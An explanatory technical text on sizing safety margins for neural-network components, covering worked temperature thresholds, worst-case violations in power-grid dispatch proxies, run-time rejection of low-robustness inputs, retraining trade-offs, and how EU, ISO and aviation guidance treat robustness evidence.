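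## From measured margins to safety margins

A safety margin is the reserve between the permitted operating range and the point of failure. It differs from a robustness margin, which is a property of the network that a tester can only estimate, and from a tolerance, which is the largest error or disturbance that a specification allows. If a specification allows a camera mount to tilt by up to 5 degrees, and the smallest tilt at which a search makes the camera's classifier fail is 12 degrees, then the tolerance is 5 degrees and the safety margin appears to be 7. If the search has missed a failure at 9 degrees, the safety margin is actually 4.

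Engineers can use a measured margin or worst-case error in four ways:

- tighten an operating limit by the network's worst-case error
- restrict operation to conditions within a measured radius
- reject an input at run time if its robustness margin is small
- retrain the network on the worst cases found, then measure again

### A worked temperature limit

Suppose a component must stay at or below 350 °C, and a surrogate network predicts its temperature from the operating conditions. The danger is that the network predicts too low a temperature, so operators allow only conditions whose prediction lies far enough below the limit:

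highest allowed prediction = limit − largest underestimate

The answer depends on how the engineer obtained the error figure:

| Source of the figure | Underestimate | Highest allowed prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Random tests | 2 °C | 348 °C |
| Adversarial search | 3.6 °C | 346.4 °C |
| Proof | at most 15 °C | 335 °C |

Only the 335 °C threshold is guaranteed to be safe. The random tests indicate how rare larger errors are, as in the Wilks test, and the search shows that the worst underestimate is at least 3.6 °C, so its true value is between 3.6 and 15 °C. If it is 4 °C, a threshold of 346 °C would be safe, and the guaranteed threshold is 11 °C lower than necessary.

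Each degree of margin reduces the usable capacity. Suppose coolant enters at 250 °C, the temperature rise is proportional to power, and full power brings the component to exactly 350 °C. The three thresholds then allow about 98%, 96.4% and 85% of full power.

A search for the largest error anywhere can also make the threshold stricter than necessary. The 3.6 °C underestimate may occur where the network predicts 290 °C, far from the limit. It is more informative to search for the highest true temperature among conditions where the network predicts at most 348 °C. If the search finds 350.9 °C, the threshold of 348 °C is unsafe. If the highest value it finds is 349.2 °C, the search has not shown the threshold to be unsafe, even though the network's error exceeds 2 °C elsewhere.

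The guarantee also depends on what "true temperature" means. If the proof compares the network with a simulation, and the simulation can be 3 °C too low, the guaranteed threshold drops to 332 °C. The worst-case errors of 3 and 3.6 °C must be added directly, giving 6.6 °C, unless someone can show that the two cannot reach their limits under the same conditions. The square root of the sum of their squares, which engineers often use to combine independent random errors, would give only 4.7 °C.

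### Why no theory sets the factor

When no useful proof is available, a designer can multiply the error found by search by a safety factor. A factor of 1.5 raises the error from 3.6 °C to 5.4 °C and puts the threshold at 344.6 °C, while a factor of 2 puts it at 342.8 °C. Matching the error bound from the proof would take a factor of about 4.2.

The safety factor has to be at least the true worst-case error divided by the error the search found, but the true worst-case error is unknown. The ratio depends on the network, the permitted set and the search. On the optical devices of Roy, Yoo and colleagues, a tester who had checked only corners of the tolerance box would have needed a factor of up to 1.9 on some models just to cover the errors that a better search found. A factor also gives no protection when the search finds no error, because any multiple of zero is zero.

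Structural engineers base safety factors on long experience of how similar materials and structures fail. A newly trained network has no such history, and retraining replaces it with a different network. A tester can gather some evidence by training small networks on the same task, finding their exact worst cases with a verifier, and running the usual adversarial search on them. If the search always finds at least 80% of the true worst-case error, that gives some support for a safety factor of 1.25. But the full-size network may have failures that are harder to find.

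### Worst cases in power-grid dispatch

Grid operators must repeatedly find the cheapest combination of generator outputs that meets demand without overloading any equipment. This calculation, called optimal power flow, is slow for large grids, so researchers train neural networks to imitate its solutions. Because the equipment limits are explicit, a neural network's worst-case error can be measured directly in megawatts above a limit.

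Venzke, Qu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Optimal Power Flow*, studied a simplified linear version of the problem on seven grids with 9 to 300 buses, the points where lines, generators and loads connect. Each load could vary between 60% and 100% of its maximum. For each grid, they drew 100,000 combinations of loads and trained five networks on 80% of them. They then used mixed-integer programming to look for the combination that breaks a limit by the most. The table compares the violation found this way with the largest violation among all 100,000 samples, averaged over the five networks.

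| Grid | Generators, samples | Generators, optimised | Lines, samples | Lines, optimised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 buses | 2.5 MW | 2.8 MW | 1.8 MW | 1.9 MW |
| 57 buses | 4.2 MW | 23.7 MW | 0 MW | 0 MW |
| 118 buses | 149.4 MW | 997.8 MW | 15.6 MW | 510.8 MW |
| 300 buses | 474.5 MW | 3,658.5 MW | 692.7 MW | 3,449.3 MW |

The optimised violation was on average 6.7 times the sampled one, and 32.7 times for the lines of the 118-bus grid. Doubling the sampled violation would have covered the optimised one in only two of the 13 comparisons with a violation, both on the smallest grid.

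Venzke and colleagues describe the optimised figures as exact guarantees, but their program assumes that any rectified unit that stayed on in all 100,000 samples, or off in all of them, does so for every permitted load. It fixed more than half of the units this way. The calculation would miss a load combination that switches one of these units, so the figures are better read as the result of a very thorough search. The true worst cases could be larger, and the zero for the 57-bus lines is not quite a guarantee.

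The same team also calculated how much more a network's dispatch can cost than the cheapest possible one. This is harder because the program has to contain the original optimisation problem as well as the network. On the two largest grids, the calculation did not finish within three hours. Later work has tried to overcome this limit. *Scalable Exact Verification of Optimization Proxies for Large-Scale Optimal Power Flow* (2024) develops exact checks for larger systems, and *Compact Optimality Verification for Optimization Proxies* (2024) looks for the largest excess cost with a more compact formulation and a gradient-based search.

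### Building the reserve into a design

A network that imitates an optimiser tends to produce answers close to the limits, because the cheapest solution often uses all the capacity of some line or generator. A small prediction error can then break a limit. *Ensuring DNN Solution Feasibility for Optimization Problems with Convex Constraints* (2021) deals with this by tightening the limits before training:

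1. It works out how far the limits can move inwards while every permitted demand still has a solution.
2. It finds a network size at which the worst-case violation of the tightened limits can be smaller than this reserve.
3. It trains the network with an algorithm that takes adversarial samples into account, to bring the cost down without breaking the original limits.

Suppose a line can carry 100 MW and the training solutions use at most 96 MW. If the network never exceeds this tightened limit by more than 3 MW, the flow never exceeds 99 MW. The method works only if the line has spare capacity. If meeting peak demand requires 98 MW on that line, no solution fits within 96 MW, so the designer has to accept a smaller reserve and use a more accurate network. The guarantee applies to convex constraints, and the paper leaves nonlinear ones for later work.

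Control engineers use the same approach for model predictive control, in which a controller repeatedly plans its next actions by solving an optimisation problem. Hertneck, Köhler and colleagues (2018), in *Learning an Approximate Model Predictive Controller with Guarantees*, designed a controller that keeps the system within its limits even if every action is wrong by up to a fixed amount. They then trained a network to imitate the controller and tested whether the network's error stayed below that amount.

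Their test uses random starting states and Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an observed success rate is likely to be from the true one. If 10,000 simulated runs all succeed, the inequality gives 99% confidence that at least 98.4% of random starts would succeed. Adversarial search could complement this test by looking for the state with the largest error. If the design allows an error of 2% in a valve command and a search finds an error of 2.4%, the network doesn't meet the condition that the controller's guarantee depends on.

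In *Real-Time Safe Control of Neural Network Dynamic Models with Sound Approximation*, Hu, Lan and Liu (2024) apply the idea to a network that predicts how a robot will move. They replace the network with upper and lower bounds that are faster to compute with, so each action gives a range of possible next states. The controller accepts an action only if every state in that range is safe. This can leave it with no acceptable action, so the team shrinks the safe region in advance. An evolutionary search adjusts the shape of the smaller region until every sampled state in it has an acceptable action.

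To extend this result from the sampled states to all states, each sampled state has to meet the safety condition with a reserve of:

ε = k_φ(2δ + 2Δf·dt + k_f·δ·dt)

Here ε is a reserve in the safety measure, not a perturbation size. Every state is within δ of a sample, Δf is the largest error introduced by the bounds, and dt is the time step. The constants k_φ and k_f are the fastest rates at which the safety measure and the network's output can change. With k_φ = 1, k_f = 2, δ = 0.01, Δf = 0.2 and dt = 0.1, the reserve is 0.02 + 0.04 + 0.002 = 0.062. The 0.04 term, nearly two thirds of the total, covers the error from the bounds.

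In this case theory does fix the size of the reserve, because the formula uses upper limits throughout. Estimating k_f from random samples, as CLEVER does, would invalidate the guarantee. The method was 10 to 100 times faster than a controller based on exact mixed-integer programming, which Hu and colleagues regard as too slow for real-time use. The guarantee applies only to the network's model of the robot, so any difference between that model and the real robot needs a separate reserve.

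### Restricting the operating range

Venzke and colleagues found that the worst load combinations lay at the edges of the permitted range, so they kept the same networks and searched a narrower range. When every load had to stay between 68% and 92% of its maximum, instead of 60% and 100%, all the worst-case figures on the three grids they examined fell below 20% of their original values. On the 118-bus grid, the worst generator violation therefore fell from 998 MW to less than 200 MW.

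The narrower range is more restrictive than it sounds because it applies to all 99 loads on that grid at once. Each load keeps 60% of its original range. If the loads varied independently and uniformly over their original ranges, the chance that all of them would fall inside the narrower ones would be 0.6⁹⁹, or about one in 10²². Real loads tend to rise and fall together, which makes the restriction less severe, but an operator should still measure how often actual conditions satisfy it.

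Venzke and colleagues instead recommend training the network on a wider range than the one in which it will operate. This keeps the full operating range usable but requires training examples from outside it. Such examples may not exist at the upper end, because the grids often had no feasible dispatch at loads above 100%.

Whether narrowing the range helps a guarantee also depends on how the engineer obtains the worst-case figure. *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow* (Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues, 2025) repeated the exercise for the full nonlinear problem, using proven upper bounds. For networks that predict generator settings, narrowing the range reduced nearly all the bounds to almost zero. For networks that predict the voltage at every bus, large bounds remained even over very small ranges. The paper attributes this to loose bounds on the nonlinear formulas that convert voltages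 into power. A designer could therefore restrict operation severely and still have no useful guarantee.

### Refusing doubtful inputs

An engineer can also leave the operating range unchanged and check each input as it arrives. In *Input Validation for Neural Networks via Runtime Local Robustness Verification*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2020) found that correctly classified inputs tend to lie much further from the decision boundary than misclassified ones. They therefore proposed rejecting any input whose robustness radius, the distance to the nearest input with a different predicted label, is below a threshold.

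The team used an incomplete verifier to obtain lower bounds on the radii of 100 inputs in each of several categories. On a convolutional network for handwritten digits, a threshold of 0.01 under ℓ∞ gave these results:

| Inputs | Share rejected |
|---|---|
| Correctly classified | 3% |
| Misclassified without any attack | 75% |
| Adversarial examples from FGSM, ε = 0.1 | 95% |
| Adversarial examples from FGSM, ε = 0.05 | 100% |
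| Adversarial examples from Carlini and Wagner's search | 100% |

The network classified 98.62% of unaltered digits correctly, so it would get 138 out of 10,000 wrong. If the rates in the table held for all 10,000, the check would reject about 103 of these errors and about 296 correctly classified digits. The error rate among accepted digits would fall from 1.38% to 0.36%, and a person or backup system would have to handle 4% of the inputs. These are rough estimates, because the rates come from 100 inputs per category and a threshold chosen after seeing the results.

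The results for adversarial examples are less reassuring. Adversarial examples just across the decision boundary have small radii, but an attacker who knows the rule can move the example further until its radius exceeds the threshold. Liu and colleagues' results suggest this too, because larger FGSM changes produced larger radii. On a CIFAR-10 network with only 73.66% accuracy, the FGSM examples were almost indistinguishable from valid inputs. A radius check therefore needs to be tested with an adaptive search, like the one Tramèr and colleagues used to defeat the noise-based detector.

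The check is practical only for networks that can be verified quickly enough. A complete verifier averaged 11 seconds per query on a network of 100 units, while the incomplete one took less than a second. One query per input is enough at run time, because the system only has to check whether the radius exceeds the threshold. A gradient search would be practical on larger networks, but it can only justify a rejection. If it finds no nearby adversarial example, the system accepts the input without a guarantee. In networks where the score margin tracks the robustness margin, it can serve as a substitute that takes less computation.

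For networks that imitate an optimiser, a run-time check can certify each answer. *Self-Certifying Primal-Dual Optimization Proxies for Large-Scale Batch Economic Dispatch* (2025) notes that such networks often perform orders of magnitude worse in the worst case than on average. It argues that using verification to decide whether to adopt a network takes a lot of computation and gives overly pessimistic conclusions. A network that does well on nearly every demand may fail the screening because it handles one badly.

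The alternative relies on duality, a standard result in optimisation. Any feasible solution of a related "dual" problem gives a lower limit on the best possible cost. Suppose one network outputs a feasible dispatch that costs €102,000, and another produces a feasible dual solution worth €100,500. No dispatch can cost less than €100,500, so this one is at most 1.5% too expensive. If the gap is too wide, the operator can send the case to a conventional solver. This method gives a guarantee for each answer instead of one worst-case figure for the whole range, but the guarantee covers only the cost. A separate check must confirm that the dispatch respects the grid's limits.

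In reinforcement learning, "safety margin" has a different meaning. *Criticality and Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning* (Grushin, Woods and colleagues, 2024) defines it as the number of consecutive random actions an agent can take before its expected loss of reward exceeds a chosen tolerance, at a stated level of confidence. Mistakes matter more when the margin is small. In the video game Beamrider, 47% of one agent's losses occurred in the 5% of moments with the smallest margins, so a supervisor could concentrate on those moments.

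This margin is measured in actions rather than distance, and it averages over random mistakes. Suppose one of nine possible actions loses 90 points and the others lose none. A random action then loses 10 points on average, which is within a tolerance of 20. An agent can therefore have a large safety margin in this sense even when a single wrong action would be disastrous.

### Retraining and measuring again

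Retraining can enlarge the safety margin without reducing the operating range, provided that the new worst case is smaller. The simplest version adds a term to the training loss that penalises broken limits. In *Physics-Informed Neural Networks for Minimising Worst-Case Violations in DC Optimal Power Flow* (2021), such a penalty reduced the worst-case violation of generator limits by at least 25%. Penalising large violations more heavily reduced it by at least another 20%.

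A penalty on the training samples covers only those samples. Giraud and colleagues instead penalised a proven upper bound on the violation over the whole range of loads. They recalculated this bound during training by propagating bounds through the network. They trained each network with and without the penalty, for grids of 57 to 793 buses, and then spent more computing time on tighter bounds for the finished networks. The table shows the results for a network that predicts the voltage at every bus in the largest grid. The figures are in "per unit" (multiples of a reference value), and the tests covered 5,000 random load combinations.

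| Violation | Largest in tests, without penalty | With penalty | Proven bound, without penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voltage | 0.01 | 0.05 | 53.0 | 0.35 |
| Generator active power | 0.75 | 0.76 | 3,820 | 4.66 |
| Generator reactive power | 0.39 | 0.54 | 3,559 | 6.72 |
| Line flow | 0.09 | 0.08 | 38.33 | 2.12 |

Giraud and colleagues present the smaller proven bounds as a large reduction in worst-case violations. But the true worst voltage violation could be anywhere from 0.01 to 53.0 without the penalty and from 0.05 to 0.35 with it. These ranges overlap, so the penalty may have made the network easier to verify without making its worst case smaller. The same is true of every comparison in the study, because no network trained with the penalty has a proven bound below the largest violation found in tests of its ordinary counterpart. An adversarial search on both networks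 might have settled the question. For example, finding a voltage violation of 0.4 in the ordinary network would have proved the improvement, because the other network's violations cannot exceed 0.35.

The smaller bound is valuable in any case, because a designer can plan for a known maximum of 0.35 but not for one of 53.0. But 0.35 is still 35% of the nominal voltage, and the team accepts that widespread use might require a smaller value. Generator settings are less of a problem because an operator can clip them to their limits. Voltages and line flows follow from the physics of the grid, so they need stronger guarantees.

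The penalty also acts on the average bound, so individual components can still have large violations. On the 118-bus grid, it reduced the worst-case violation to under 0.5% of capacity for more than 70% of the generator limits, but one generator's active-power violation could still reach 10.83%. A designer who sets a separate reserve for each component needs the individual bounds.

When a proof is infeasible, a search can supply the worst cases. *Adversarially Robust Learning for Security-Constrained Optimal Power Flow* (2021) applies this approach to the dispatch, without a trained network. It uses PGD to find the most damaging combinations of equipment failures and then adjusts the dispatch to withstand them. A grid with 1,000 components has about 166 million possible triple failures, too many to check one by one. On the triple failures tested, the method reduced violations by a factor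 of three to four compared with ordinary optimal power flow, and by almost five compared with a method that prepares for single failures.

Retraining can reduce accuracy under ordinary conditions. On the 793-bus grid, Giraud and colleagues' penalty reduced how accurately the predicted voltages matched demand at individual buses, from 89.5% to 84.9% for active power and from 81.7% to 72.0% for reactive power. On the 300-bus grid, both accuracies rose slightly. The penalty also lengthened training on the 793-bus grid from 19.9 to 28.3 hours.

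For a robot, lower accuracy on ordinary inputs can itself be dangerous. In *Adversarial Training is Not Ready for Robot Learning*, Lechner, Hasani and colleagues (2021) tested a mobile robot that follows a person from about one metre away. One network recognises the gestures that start and stop the robot, and another steers it using laser scans. Networks with ordinary training performed best in real runs, although certain adversarial patterns could make the robot crash. Networks proven to withstand such patterns performed significantly worse, and the strictness of the safety requirement affected performance most.

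Lechner and colleagues attribute this to where the network makes its errors. Their training method forces the loss below a threshold throughout the protected regions. If the network cannot fit all the data that well, its remaining errors lie mostly outside those regions, where the robot may spend much of its time. Better training methods may have reduced this drop in ordinary performance since 2021, but the result is a reason to measure both ordinary and worst-case performance again after retraining.

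### Laws, standards and guidance

Official texts generally require evidence of robustness without fixing a numerical margin. Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It lists adversarial examples among the threats that security measures must address where appropriate, but does not prescribe adversarial searches or robustness proofs. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that the duties for high-risk systems now begin on 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028.

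Siedel, Gupta and Morozov point out in *A Practical Approach to Evaluating the Adversarial Distance for Machine Learning Classifiers* (2024) that the Act encourages the development of measurement methods, but that no standard, widely applicable method existed yet. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are responsible for turning the Act's general requirements into technical standards. Where those standards do not specify a method, developers have to justify their own choice.

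Siedel and colleagues propose reporting the distance to the nearest adversarial example instead of robust accuracy at a single ε, because two networks can both score 0% at that ε even though one withstands changes almost that large and the other fails at the slightest change. They also computed CLEVER scores as estimated lower bounds on this distance, but found them disappointing.

The ISO/IEC 24029 series covers both kinds of evidence. Part 1, a technical report from 2021, surveys statistical, formal and empirical methods for assessing the robustness of neural networks. Part 2, a standard from 2023, explains how to use formal methods, including the proofs that verifiers produce. Neither part requires a proof for every network, because such a requirement would come from the law, contract or certification scheme that refers to the standard.

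The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published a second edition of its concept paper on machine learning in 2024. EASA expects applicants to define the conditions in which a system will operate and to verify that the trained model is stable and robust there, including under adverse conditions. Formal methods and testing are both possible ways to provide this evidence. For either method, the defined operating conditions determine the permitted set.

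On 9 November 2026, NIST (2026) published a new draft of its taxonomy of attacks and countermeasures, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2026), with comments due by 18 December. The draft concentrates on attacks against AI agents, which NIST now calls "agentic SI systems", where SI stands for "super intelligence". It is meant to provide a common vocabulary for other standards and future practice guides. Such a taxonomy can help a tester describe which attacks a search covered, but the designer and whoever approves the system still choose between a search and a proof and set the size of the reserve.
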